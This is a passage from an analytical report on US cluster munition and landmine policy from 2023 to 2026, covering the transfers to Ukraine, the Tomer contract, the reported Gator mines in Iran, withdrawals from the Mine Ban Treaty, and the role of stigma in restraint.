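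Ukraine promised in writing not to fire the shells in populated urban areas and to record where it used them, so that deminers could find the duds after the war. Its defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, added that Ukrainian forces would use the shells only within Ukraine's internationally recognised territory. These promises had some weight because most of the duds would lie on Ukrainian land, where they would endanger the country's own farmers.

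However, the United States had no sure way of checking. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) mentions reports that Ukrainian forces had used cluster munitions inside Russia, but the researchers could not verify them. If the reports are true and the weapons were American, Ukraine broke Reznikov's promise.

Even at 2.35 percent, the shells failed more than twice as often as the export law's 1 percent limit allows. Biden got around the limit by using the Foreign Assistance Act. According to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026), the act lets a president exempt a particular piece of military aid from the limit by declaring it "vital to the security interests of the United States" and notifying Congress.

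The waiver makes it hard to sustain Truthdig's claim that the transfer "appeared to violate U.S. law". International law did not forbid the transfer, because neither the United States nor Ukraine had joined the convention. Goldman (2023), in *No legal reason against giving cluster bombs to Ukraine but moral?*, argued that the weapons are not illegal in themselves, although firing them at civilians is.

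Congress kept renewing the export limit after the transfers began, but a president could bypass it by invoking national security.

### Allied objections and the route through Germany

More than two-thirds of NATO's members had banned the weapon, according to *White House defends giving cluster bombs to Ukraine* (Miller, Copp and Baldor, 2023). Britain, Canada and Spain publicly distanced themselves from the decision. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said that Britain had joined the convention and discouraged the use of cluster munitions, as the convention requires. None of the three countries stopped its military aid to Ukraine over the decision. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the German president, defended his country's support for the ban but said that Germany should not block the United States.

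Germany was more closely involved than the other objectors. The American weapons reached Ukraine through Germany and Poland, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026). Poland never joined the convention, but Germany is a member, so it may not transfer cluster munitions or help anyone else do so.

Whether Germany broke that rule depends on what the treaty means by "transfer" and "assistance". The convention defines a transfer as the movement of cluster munitions into or out of a country together with a change of title and control. If the shells remained American property while they crossed Germany, Germany did not transfer them. The ban on assistance is harder to apply, because the convention has no article on transit and its members disagree about whether letting another state's weapons pass counts as assistance. The United States removed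 its cluster shells from Norway in 2010 because of Norway's concerns, but the convention did not stop the 2023 shipments through Germany.

### Seven transfers and two votes in the House

The cluster munition transfers to Ukraine, intended as a stopgap, continued for at least fifteen months. Human Rights Watch counts at least seven between July 2023 and October 2024. The Biden administration did not disclose the quantities in any of them, so outsiders cannot estimate how many unexploded American submunitions now lie in Ukraine. From October 2023 the deliveries also included a version of the ATACMS ballistic missile that releases hundreds of submunitions.

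Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) counts 927 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in Ukraine in 2025, 902 of them during attacks and 25 by duds. Russia and Ukraine both used cluster munitions that year, and these totals do not separate casualties by which side fired them.

Some members of Congress tried to stop the transfers. On 13 July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have barred cluster munitions for Ukraine. Common Dreams' *Warning of 'Lasting Risk to Civilians,' Groups Urge Congress to Block Purchase* notes that a House vote came only a week after Biden's decision. In September the House voted 269 to 160 against another attempt, made through the defence spending bill.

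The tallies are a poor measure of opposition to the weapon. Marjorie Taylor Greene, the Republican who proposed the July amendment, opposed all military aid to Ukraine, as did some of her colleagues. Other members disliked cluster munitions but did not want to deny Ukraine ammunition during an offensive. In both votes, a large majority of the House was unwilling to stop these deliveries, but it might have voted differently on sending the same shells to a country that was not under attack.

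### Lithuania leaves the convention

In September 2024, Lithuania, which borders Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad, decided to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. According to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*, 47 countries formally condemned it.

Common Dreams attributes Lithuania's decision to the threat from Russia. Neither it, JURIST nor Humanity & Inclusion reports the Lithuanian government citing American conduct, but critics of American policy have linked the two. Truthdig lists Lithuania among the states that became interested in cluster munitions after Ukraine began to fire American ones. It also quotes Ursala Knudsen-Latta of the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group, who fears that continued American involvement "will only encourage more allies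 to do the same".

The timing fits her concern, since Lithuania decided to leave fourteen months after Biden's announcement. By then the United States, NATO's most powerful member, had declared the weapon useful against the Russian army, which Lithuania feared. But Lithuania could have concluded the same from Russia's own heavy use of cluster munitions in Ukraine. The American example may have made leaving easier to defend, but there is no good evidence that it caused the decision.

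Supporters of the ban also disputed the military case for cluster munitions. Herby and Gabelnick (2024) pointed out in *No, NATO doesn't need to return to failed cluster munitions* that many more accurate and reliable weapons had become available since cluster munition production peaked during the Cold War. But better weapons help a small country only if it can buy enough of them, and the United States sent cluster shells in 2023 because ordinary shells were in short supply.

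### The contract with Tomer

The transfers to Ukraine used up old stock, but in September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year contract for new cluster munitions with Tomer, a company owned by the Israeli state. The Intercept revealed the deal in February 2026. Human Rights Watch gives its value as at least $210 million, and Common Dreams reports that the Pentagon did not invite competing bids.

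The weapon is the XM1208, a 155 mm artillery shell. The Pentagon needed no new policy to buy it, because the 2017 policy allowed the purchase of cluster munitions with a dud rate of no more than 1 percent. Before the Tomer contract, the Pentagon had used that policy mainly to buy weapons the international ban does not cover, such as the Swedish BONUS shell. The Tomer contract is worth about as much as the BONUS purchases, but it is for a shell that the convention prohibits its members from having.

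Israel resumed production of cluster munitions to fill the American order, according to Mine Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026), a press release for *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, the campaign's annual survey. Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. Textron had ended production in the United States nine years before the order.

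Each of the XM1208's nine bomblets contains 1,200 pieces of tungsten, so one shell scatters 10,800 fragments. An Army notice says the shell will allow troops to "effectively engage imprecisely located enemies within an area", meaning enemies whose position they know only roughly. In an open letter to Congress, 36 human rights, peace and religious groups argued that weapons with such a wide spread are very difficult to confine to military targets.

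Military contractors say that less than 1 percent of the bomblets fail in tests. The Intercept, quoted by Common Dreams, attributes the low rate to more complex fuzes and to self-destruct features meant to destroy bomblets that do not explode on landing. If the claim is correct, the new shell is far safer than the old ones. At a 1 percent failure rate, 100 of the new shells would leave about nine duds. Even at 2 percent, 100 of the 203 mm cluster shells that Türkiye wants to send to Ukraine, with 180 submunitions each, would leave 360.

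Researchers told The Intercept that low failure rates in tests do not reflect how such weapons perform in combat. The clearance figures from Kuwait, though flawed, had already cast doubt on the Pentagon's failure rate for its self-destructing mines. Nobody has reported combat results for the XM1208 that could settle the question.

The Army plans to make the shell in the United States as well. In late 2025 its contracting office invited bids and required bidders to be able to make at least 30,000 rounds a year. That many rounds would contain 270,000 bomblets. If troops fired them all, a dud rate of 1 percent would leave 2,700 unexploded bomblets, and a rate of 5 percent would leave 13,500.

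Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), which presents the Monitor's findings in German, reports no evidence of new development or production of cluster munitions in the United States but says that the country apparently plans to produce them in future. The Pentagon did not answer when Responsible Statecraft, which first published the article carried by Truthdig, asked how it intended to use the new shells.

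### Admiral Cooper's condemnation of Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, shortly after news of the contract broke. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel, some carrying submunitions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran Unlawful Cluster Munition Strikes on Israel* (2026) mapped confirmed impacts and drew on witness interviews. The organisation wrote to the Iranian government on 25 March and had received no reply when it published the report four days later. The National (2026) cites the Monitor's account of three attacks that killed at least eight people and injured dozens.

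On 17 March Admiral Brad Cooper condemned Iran's "reckless" use of an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". Cooper headed US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. Washington could easily defend the claim that Iran had used the weapon recklessly, since the missiles had hit populated areas. But calling the weapon "inherently indiscriminate" means that it cannot be used in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, whoever fires it, which is the reasoning behind the ban that the United States has refused to join.

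Cooper's description of cluster munitions as indiscriminate by nature contradicted American policy. The 2017 policy, still in force when he spoke, set no deadline for giving up older cluster munitions and allowed combatant commanders, including Cooper, to approve their use.

Three months earlier, in December 2025, the United States had also voted for the first time against a UN General Assembly resolution supporting the convention. The Assembly has voted on such a resolution every year since 2015. In 2025, Russia cast the only other vote against, while 138 states voted in favour, 25 of them from outside the convention.

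Human Rights Watch said that Cooper's statement contradicted American policy but might reflect a change in how the military sees the weapon. There is little evidence of such a change. The Pentagon did not cancel the Tomer contract, and in August the State Department told Congress that it was ready to let Türkiye send Ukraine tens of thousands of old cluster munitions. The statement more likely shows that Cooper expected the accusation to damage Iran's reputation.

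### Unverified reports of American or Israeli use in Iran

There were also reports of cluster munition use against Iran during the war. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, published on 8 September, covers the period from mid-2025 to mid-2026. It lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as confirmed users, but not the United States or Israel. It states that reports of use in Iran by "Israel and/or the US" could not be verified. Nicolo Scarpat, a policy researcher, told The National the same.

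The phrase "and/or" leaves open which of the two countries might have been responsible. The Monitor did not establish that either had used cluster munitions in Iran, but it did not rule this out. It also lists Iran among the places where use or possible use in 2025 and 2026 is thought to have left new contamination. Because the list includes suspected cases, it does not confirm that cluster munitions were used there.

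The al-Majala strike of 2009 remains the last known American use of cluster munitions. Reports that American forces scattered Gator antivehicle mines in Iran concern a different weapon.

### The planned transfer from Türkiye

On 3 August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 more cluster munitions from Türkiye, which has held them for decades and is outside the convention. The weapons are American designs, and Türkiye made some of them under licences that began in 1987. It needs American consent to transfer them to another country. The Congressional Record published the notices on 6 August.

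| Weapon | Number | Submunitions in each | Total submunitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| M509A1 203 mm artillery shell | 47,000 | 180 | 8,460,000 |
| M26 rocket | 2,524 | 644 | 1,625,456 |
| M39 ATACMS missile | 70 | 950 | 66,500 |
| Total | 49,594 | | 10,151,956 |

The package, which also includes Türkiye's twelve M270 rocket launchers, contains more than five times as many submunitions as were fired in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At the dud rates of 2 to 40 percent that Basmaci and Chappell give for cluster munitions, these would leave about 200,000 to 4 million duds. The American army stopped using the 203 mm shells in 1994, when it retired the howitzers that fired them, so the ammunition is more than thirty years old.

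The State Department said Türkiye wanted to reduce its old stocks and spend the money on modernising and maintaining other systems. Ukraine wanted more firepower and already had munitions of the same or a similar type. Human Rights Watch called the plan a $256 million deal. According to *Госдеп США готов разрешить Турции передать Украине 70 ракет ATACMS*, a report by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, that figure is what the launchers, rockets and shells originally cost, and a separate notice gives about $28 million for the missiles. The notices do not disclose what Ukraine would pay.

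The plan raises legal questions in two countries. The export limit of 1 percent still applies in the United States, and it is not publicly known whether Trump has issued a waiver like Biden's. The shells and rockets would pass through VTIC International, a Bulgarian company, and through Turkish and American firms. Bulgaria belongs to the convention, so it must prevent companies under its jurisdiction from transferring cluster munitions or helping others to do so. Its position is harder than Germany's in 2023 because a Bulgarian company would take part in the deal itself.

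Türkiye had long declared that it would neither use nor transfer cluster munitions, according to Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US congress records show*. After the plan became public, however, the main obstacle was Russia rather than the convention. On 15 August Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said that Moscow had asked Ankara and Washington for explanations, and warned of serious damage to its relations with both.

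Congress could have blocked the transfer by passing a joint resolution. The Insider gives the review period as thirty days, which would have ended in early September. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet gives an earlier end date, 18 August, in *Ukrayna’ya mühimmat satışına ‘Rusya’ freni*. According to the notice, the transfer would follow as soon as the review was over, but a senior source told Cumhuriyet that the sale still needed another decision from Congress and would take time. The newspaper took this to mean that Ankara was slowing the sale to protect its relations with Moscow, which is plausible but depends on one unnamed source.

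By mid-September Russia was still waiting for Türkiye's explanation, according to Alexander Grushko, a deputy foreign minister quoted in Life.ru's *МИД*. On 30 October General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, said that Washington had approved "every single third-party transfer" requested of it, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US approves $2.1 billion Patriot missile sale to Ukraine*. He was discussing American weapons that European allies had bought for Ukraine and did not mention the Turkish munitions. There is no public confirmation that Washington gave final approval or that any of them reached Ukraine.

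## 2023 to 2026: antipersonnel mines sent to Ukraine, limits lifted and mines reported in Iran

The Biden administration sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines as well as cluster munitions. It agreed to supply non-persistent mines from American stocks on 20 November 2024, and agreed to a second delivery on 2 December. These were the first publicly known American transfers of antipersonnel mines for use in a war since Congress halted exports in 1992.

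### A "limited exception" for Ukraine

The deliveries broke two promises in Biden's June 2022 policy. The first, quoted by the Stimson Center, ruled out transfers "except when necessary for activities related to mine detection or removal" or for destruction. The second was not to help or encourage anyone outside Korea to do what the Mine Ban Treaty forbids. Ukraine belongs to the treaty, which prohibits members from acquiring or laying antipersonnel mines.

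The administration called the deliveries a "limited exception" to its policy, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). The policy contained no exception for an ally at war, but a president can depart from his own policy without asking Congress. The 1992 export moratorium, however, was a law. Congress had always given it an expiry date, and the renewals described earlier ran only to 2014. If it had lapsed, Biden needed no waiver. If Congress had extended it again, he needed authority from another law, as he had for cluster munitions.

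International law was less of an obstacle for the United States than for Ukraine, because the Mine Ban Treaty binds Ukraine but not the United States. Amended Protocol II did not prevent the mine deliveries.

The United States had made no antipersonnel mines since 1997, so those it sent to Ukraine were at least 27 years old. The Stimson Center says mines this old have unpredictable and often unknown failure rates. Based on the Pentagon's estimate of battery life, some may have expired by 2024. Age could make the mines less useful to Ukrainian troops and make the self-destruct timers less reliable.

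Members of the treaty met in Siem Reap, Cambodia, from 25 to 29 November 2024, for a conference they hold every five years. The Stimson Center describes widespread criticism of the American decision at home and abroad. The administration nevertheless announced the second delivery three days after the conference ended.

In July 2025 Ukraine told the other members that it was suspending the treaty's operation, although the text has no provision for this. Abramson reports that members meeting in Geneva that December affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to work within it. Ukraine did not attend the meeting.

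Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) said that photographs and videos increasingly indicated new mine use by Ukrainian forces, though the scale was unclear. A year later, Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine was using and producing antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones and others dropped by drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine was therefore not relying only on American supplies. Abramson could not tell whether Trump had continued the American deliveries.

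### Hegseth's memorandum of December 2025

Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, signed a new Department of War memorandum on mines on 2 December 2025, the second day of the Geneva meeting. The Washington Post made it public on 19 December in a story that the Daily Herald also ran, under the title *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. The memorandum orders a review of mine policy and sets interim rules that took effect immediately.

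It first notes that Trump had rescinded Biden's policy, National Security Memorandum 17. Hegseth then cancelled the rules the Pentagon had issued in March 2023 to carry out that policy. The table compares the main interim rules with Biden's.

| Subject | Biden, 2022 | Interim policy, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Antipersonnel mines only in Korea | No express geographic limits |
| Approval | Not stated in the public fact sheet | Combatant commanders, who inform the secretary afterwards |
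| New mines | No antipersonnel mines developed, made or bought | Non-persistent mines allowed |
| Transfer | Only for detection, clearance or destruction | Only as American law provides |
| Stockpile | Destroy antipersonnel mines Korea does not require | Destroy only inoperable or unsafe mines |

Commanders may approve non-persistent mines when they are "necessary for mission success in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Mark Esper's 2020 policy set almost the same test, and a commander fighting a large war could easily meet it. Any limits on where troops may lay mines now belong in each operation's rules of engagement. The military usually keeps those rules secret, so outsiders may not know what limits apply.

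The change on stockpiles reverses a promise that Obama made and Biden renewed. The services must keep every mine that still works safely, including those in the inactive stockpile. Their batteries are still ageing, however, so the United States would need to replace them or make new mines to have working antipersonnel mines after the mid-2030s. The interim policy allows either. The Pentagon had similar permission to acquire mines under the 2020 policy but bought none.

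Hegseth's argument also follows Esper's closely, and both men call mines a "force multiplier". But Esper's memorandum cited a study the Pentagon had completed in 2018, while Hegseth ordered his study after the president had cancelled the old policy. Hegseth told the officials conducting it what he expected them to recommend, including no geographic limits, authority for commanders, continued development of weapons that deny ground to an enemy, and an end to the destruction of usable mines.

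Amnesty International called the reversal a "devastating decision", as Common Dreams reported.

### What the interim policy kept

American forces still may not use persistent mines. Every activated mine, whether laid by hand or scattered from the air, must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. This rule is stricter than Amended Protocol II for antivehicle mines. The memorandum does not set its own maximum failure rate, but it directs the services to keep checking the reliability of stored mines.

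The memorandum also repeats the protocol's main duties. Forces that scatter antipersonnel mines must use types that common detectors can find. They must record minefields, take feasible precautions to protect civilians and deal with the mines promptly after fighting ends. They must give effective advance warning when mines may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". That exception could remove much of the warning duty's value in a surprise air attack.

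Two clauses on old persistent mines are hard to reconcile. Under one, the services are to destroy only mines that are inoperable or unsafe. The other allows them to keep a limited number for training deminers and improving clearance methods. It is unclear what should happen to working mines beyond that number, since the services may not use them in war but the first clause appears to prevent their destruction.

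The interim policy's transfer rule forbids transfers of mines except as American law provides, so it adds little protection beyond the law itself. Biden had to make an exception to his own policy to send Ukraine antipersonnel mines. Under the interim policy, a president could send the same mines without an exception if no law prohibited it.

### No published final policy

Hegseth gave officials 90 days, until 2 March 2026, to recommend a new policy, but set no deadline for signing one. The interim rules remain in force until he signs a final policy. There is no public record that he has, but he could have done so without an announcement, since the public did not know about the December memorandum for 17 days.

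After reports that American aircraft had scattered mines over an Iranian village, Human Rights Watch sent its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), dated 3 April. The letter contained thirteen questions, including what the current landmine policy was and whether it had recently changed. Human Rights Watch asked for an answer by 17 April, but no reply is publicly known.

### The mines near Shiraz

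On 26 March 2026, almost a month into the war with Iran, Iranian state media published photographs of metal canisters in Kafari, a village near the southern city of Shiraz. They described the canisters as slightly larger than tuna cans and warned residents not to touch them. Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using publicly available images, reported that the canisters appeared to be American Gator mines.

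Three weapons specialists identified the objects for Bellingcat as BLU-91/B mines, the antivehicle type in the Gator system. Four experts consulted by the Washington Post agreed, according to the Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). Some of the mines had square adaptors that steady them as they fall. Related mines launched from trucks and helicopters lack this part, which indicates that aircraft dropped the mines that had it.

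The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), an online catalogue of weapons photographed in wars, gives the same identification. But its note comes from Armament Research Services, whose director was one of Bellingcat's three specialists, so it is not independent confirmation.

Bellingcat established the location by matching scenery in a video by Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist, to two points in Kafari. It counted at least three mines, about two kilometres from the reported entrance to an underground missile base. Mines there could have stopped mobile launchers from leaving the base, or kept excavators from reopening entrances that bombs had blocked. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*, thought such a campaign made military sense because Iran was still firing missiles despite heavy bombing. They added that mines inside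 a base's guarded perimeter would pose far less danger to civilians than mines on ordinary roads. That is probably true, but Kafari is an inhabited village.

The case against the United States rests largely on ruling out other countries. It is the only country in the war known to have Gator mines. Bellingcat found no record of their transfer to Israel, and they were developed after the United States had stopped arming Iran. Israel's military denied involvement and called the reports misleading, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk's summary of a CNN investigation.

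Lascaris was in Iran with the government's permission, and its representatives accompanied him. Altman and colleagues could not rule out that Iran had obtained real mines or made copies and placed them there for propaganda, although they thought this unlikely. CBS News reported in *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* that it could not independently verify the images.

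US Central Command released a photograph of an F-16 carrying munitions built around the container used for Gator. The Open Source Munitions Portal says the picture may be linked to the mines in Iran, but several other cluster weapons use the same family of containers. American use remains the most likely explanation for the mines in Kafari, mainly because nobody else is known to have had them.

### Casualties and official silence

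Reports of the number killed differ, and no independent investigation has established a total. Iranian state television said the devices had killed several people. Bellingcat (2026), citing local reports, said on social media that at least two people had died. The Post quoted an Iranian state agency as saying that at least one person had died and others were injured. Witnesses told Lascaris that one victim was a 31-year-old father.

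The BLU-91/B has a magnetic sensor that detects large vehicles, so a person walking past should not set it off. But it may explode if someone moves it, because it can detect a change in its position. This could explain local reports that a man died after picking one up near his car. The mine can also explode untouched, because crews set it to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. It may go off earlier than the set time, without warning to anyone nearby.

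American officials neither confirmed nor denied using the mines. Central Command declined to comment to CBS News and the Post, and the Pentagon had not replied to Bellingcat when Bellingcat published its report. On 30 March a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, whether Trump had approved using mines in Iran. She replied, "I don't have any comment on that report today," according to PBS NewsHour's *Leavitt won't comment on reports U.S. landmines have been spotted in Iran* (2026).

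Some senators treated the reports as credible. In an April letter to Hegseth, published by Senator Luján's office (2026), they listed scatterable antitank mines in Iranian villages among the war's preventable harms to civilians and mentioned one reported death.

If the United States dropped these mines, it was the first known American use of scatterable antivehicle mines since 1991. The one acknowledged American use of an antipersonnel mine since then was in Afghanistan in 2002. The Post, citing Pentagon records, says special operations troops used the weapon while waiting for a helicopter to pick them up.

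### Why Landmine Monitor wrote "possibly"

No image from Kafari shows a BLU-92/B, the antipersonnel mine in the Gator system, although standard dispensers hold both antipersonnel and antivehicle mines. The two types are easy to tell apart when intact and in view, because the antipersonnel mine has four ports on top that fire out tripwires, while the antivehicle mine has a flat top.

| Dispenser | Antivehicle mines | Antipersonnel mines | Total |
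|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force CBU-89/B | 72 | 22 | 94 |
| Navy CBU-78/B | 45 | 15 | 60 |

Amael Kotlarski, a weapons specialist at the defence publisher Janes, told Bellingcat that people might not yet have found the antipersonnel mines, or that American crews might have used dispensers loaded only with antivehicle mines to reduce the danger to civilians. Altman and colleagues note that the United States has at least tested such dispensers.

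The images show too few mines to establish whether antipersonnel mines were dropped along with the antivehicle mines. Lascaris saw four, while a single standard dispenser scatters at least 60 over about 650 by 200 metres. If a mixed load had fallen and both types were equally easy to find, four mines picked at random would all be antivehicle mines about a third of the time. Iranian media published other photographs, but these could include the same mines. A ground survey of the whole area soon after the drop would have provided much better evidence.

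Landmine Monitor 2026, published on 24 November, listed the United States only as "possibly" among the states outside the Mine Ban Treaty that had recently used mines. The passage quoted by Common Dreams says that American forces may have used antivehicle mines, but not that anyone found antipersonnel mines, the type the treaty prohibits. "Possibly" is appropriate because Washington has not admitted dropping any mines and nobody has identified antipersonnel mines. The Insider did not distinguish between the two types when it reported that the Monitor had found signs of possible American use of antipersonnel mines.

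The reports also provide little evidence about the effect of Hegseth's memorandum. Biden's policy restricted only antipersonnel mines, so it would have allowed American aircraft to drop a purely antivehicle load in Iran. It would have prohibited a mixed load, which the head of Central Command can approve under the interim policy. Altman and colleagues wrote that the United States did not allow the use of antipersonnel mines, which was no longer correct by March 2026.

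### Five countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and early 2026. Ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five governments gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August, which started the six-month waiting period.

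Abramson reports that the five countries presented their decisions as a response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) quotes them citing the "security situation in our region". All five border Russia or lie close to it. Their military case resembles the one American commanders made for Korea.

Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, doubted that the mines would help much. She told journalists that the governments wanted to show their people they were doing something, and would do better to buy advanced equipment. She said the war in Ukraine now centred on drones, and mines could not protect anyone from those. Her objection is fair if mines are treated as a complete defence, but the governments want them to slow infantry, which drones have not replaced.

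The mine deliveries to Ukraine are a more plausible influence on the withdrawals than Hegseth's memorandum, which cannot have caused them because he signed it more than three months after the last notice. The deliveries came about four months before the Baltic and Polish ministers recommended withdrawal, and they showed NATO allies that the United States considered antipersonnel mines useful against the Russian army. Having just supplied the mines, the United States was also poorly placed to criticise an ally for wanting them.

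The five countries that withdrew from the treaty gave reasons that concern Russia, which they saw as a threat and which had used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine. All five had joined while the United States remained outside, so they had not needed an American example to give up the weapon. Even if Biden had refused to send mines, they would still have bordered Russia and had the same military argument for withdrawing. The American deliveries probably made withdrawal easier to defend, but the five had enough reason to withdraw without them.

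The Friends Committee on National Legislation argues that the 2025 American policy further eroded the international norm. Five American allies had already announced that they would leave the mine ban treaty, but the argument could still hold because it concerns the policy's effect on other states from then on. The allies' decisions could also have influenced the American policy, since they left Washington less isolated among its allies, though Hegseth's memorandum does not mention them.

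At the Geneva meeting in December 2025, treaty members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and called them a setback. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording did not reflect how serious the consequences were.

Poland and Finland are preparing to rebuild their stocks. Landmine Monitor reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, which could start production as early as the end of 2026. That is more than the 14 million the Pentagon held in 1997. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies. Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. If carried out, these plans could recreate a European supply of new antipersonnel mines.

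### The interruption of American demining aid

The United States had also long been the largest donor to mine clearance. PUKMEDIA's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High as Conflicts Intensify* puts its share at around one third of global contributions before the cuts. In January 2025 the Trump administration began a review of foreign aid and ordered mine-clearing groups that depended on the money to stop work immediately. According to a Century Foundation report cited by Common Dreams, the State Department ended or did not renew nearly 100 security assistance programmes, including some for demining.

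Mine action programmes closed in Afghanistan, Colombia, Iraq, Tajikistan, Yemen and Zimbabwe, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025). Ruth Bottomley, a Landmine Monitor researcher who studies funding, said that the funding freeze had stalled some programmes and ended others, and blamed the sector's dependence on a few large donors.

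The next year's Monitor found that total clearance funding had nevertheless remained stable in 2025. Ukraine received 28 percent of the money, while funding fell for Afghanistan, Colombia and Iraq, three of the countries where programmes had closed. When funding stops suddenly, clearance groups may also have to dismiss trained staff and leave fields half searched, damage that annual totals don't show.

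Less land was declared safe in 2025 than in 2024, and recorded casualties rose 10 percent. The freeze may have contributed to the slower clearance, but the Monitor attributes the rise in casualties mainly to new mines in Myanmar and the return of refugees to contaminated land in Syria. In his memorandum, Hegseth said that the new mine policy would enable the United States to remain "a global leader" in clearing unexploded ordnance, but did not say how much the government would spend or which interrupted programmes would resume.

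## How much of the restraint was due to stigma

Stigma explains some of the American restraint, but probably less than half. The best evidence for it is the White House order that stopped American cluster bombing over Kosovo in 1999, and the effort officials have put into defending both weapons. But no president emptied the stockpiles, which is the best evidence against it. Four other explanations also fit much of the record. The weapons may have had little military value, American forces may have had no occasion to use them, Congress may have imposed limits, or allies that had joined the treaties may have needed the United States to hold back.

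### Five explanations and what would follow from each

Stigma attaches to the weapon itself, so a commander who avoids mines because he fears killing his own soldiers, or because he has a better weapon, is not responding to stigma. If only one explanation were true, the record should roughly match one row of this table.

| Explanation | Use | Production | Transfer | Stockpiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
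| Stigma | Commanders avoid the weapon even where it is lawful and useful | Companies turn down profitable orders | Officials refuse even friendly states | Stocks shrink because owning them is embarrassing |
| Low military value | Rare in any war | Ends without protest from the military | Officials readily give away old stock | The military retires stocks and does not replace them |
| Lack of occasion | Resumes in the first suitable war | Resumes when stocks run low | Goes ahead when a friendly state has a suitable war | Stocks stay |
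| Congress | Continues unless a law covers it | Depends on the budget | Stops under a law, resumes if the law lapses or the president waives it | Stocks stay unless a law requires destruction |
| Needs of treaty-bound allies | Stops in joint operations but not in others | Little effect | Avoids allied territory | Stocks leave allied territory |

The explanations overlap because disapproval can also work indirectly. Members of Congress may have banned mine exports because they found mines abhorrent, and a NATO government may have joined the landmine ban because its voters felt the same way. If an American general then keeps Gator mines out of a joint operation to help that ally, stigma would still be one of the causes, whatever he thinks of mines. The record rarely shows how important it was.

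The next table tests the explanations against the hardest cases. It counts stigma as an explanation only where disapproval of the weapon could have directly influenced an American decision.

| Case | Stigma | Low value | No occasion | Congress | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent mines stayed in storage in the Gulf War, 1991 | Neutral | For | Against | Neutral | Neutral |
| Mine exports stopped, 1992 | Weakly for | Neutral | Neutral | For | Neutral |
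| American forces fired cluster munitions but almost no mines, 1999 to 2003 | For | For | Against | Against | For |
| American cluster bombing stopped over Kosovo, May 1999 | For | Against | Against | Neutral | Against |
| The Pentagon bought no mines under the 2020 policy | Weakly for | Neutral | For | Neutral | Neutral |
| Both weapons went to Ukraine, 2023 and 2024 | Against | Against | For | Weakly for | Against |
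| Large stocks remained throughout | Against | Against | For | For | Neutral |

None of the explanations in the table fits every case. A lack of occasion to use the weapons fits the record well from 2020 onwards but poorly in the 1990s, when American forces were fighting wars and left most of their mines unused. Stigma fits best in the middle of the period, between the mine ban campaign and the invasion of Iraq.

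### Restraint before the treaties

The Army still bought nearly 80,000 persistent antipersonnel mines in 1990, the year before the Gulf War, for $1.9 million, or about $24 each, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. In 1991 American troops left such mines in storage, in large part because commanders feared killing their own soldiers. That fear gave reason to doubt the weapon's value before there was any large public campaign against it.

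Public concern about mines came later, and it also grew partly out of military concerns. *Influence and Outcome*, a study of how the United States made its mine policy in the 1990s, describes a long debate among foreign policy elites and defence experts that reached the wider public in the spring of 1996. One reason was Bosnia, where American and other NATO troops had arrived in late 1995. Military leaders worried publicly about what would happen when the frozen ground, which held thousands of mines, thawed.

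Many Americans therefore probably first thought of mines as a danger to American soldiers. People who object to mines for that reason might accept an American mine that switches itself off before American troops arrive, and the Bush administration offered something similar in 2004. Campaigners wanted a broader objection to any mine a civilian could step on.

The best-known account of how campaigners worked against landmines is *Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price 1998). Scholars had shown that private groups could create international norms on subjects such as human rights. Price chose mines as a hard case because scholars usually assumed that states defined their own security interests. He argues that a network of campaigners taught governments to see those interests differently.

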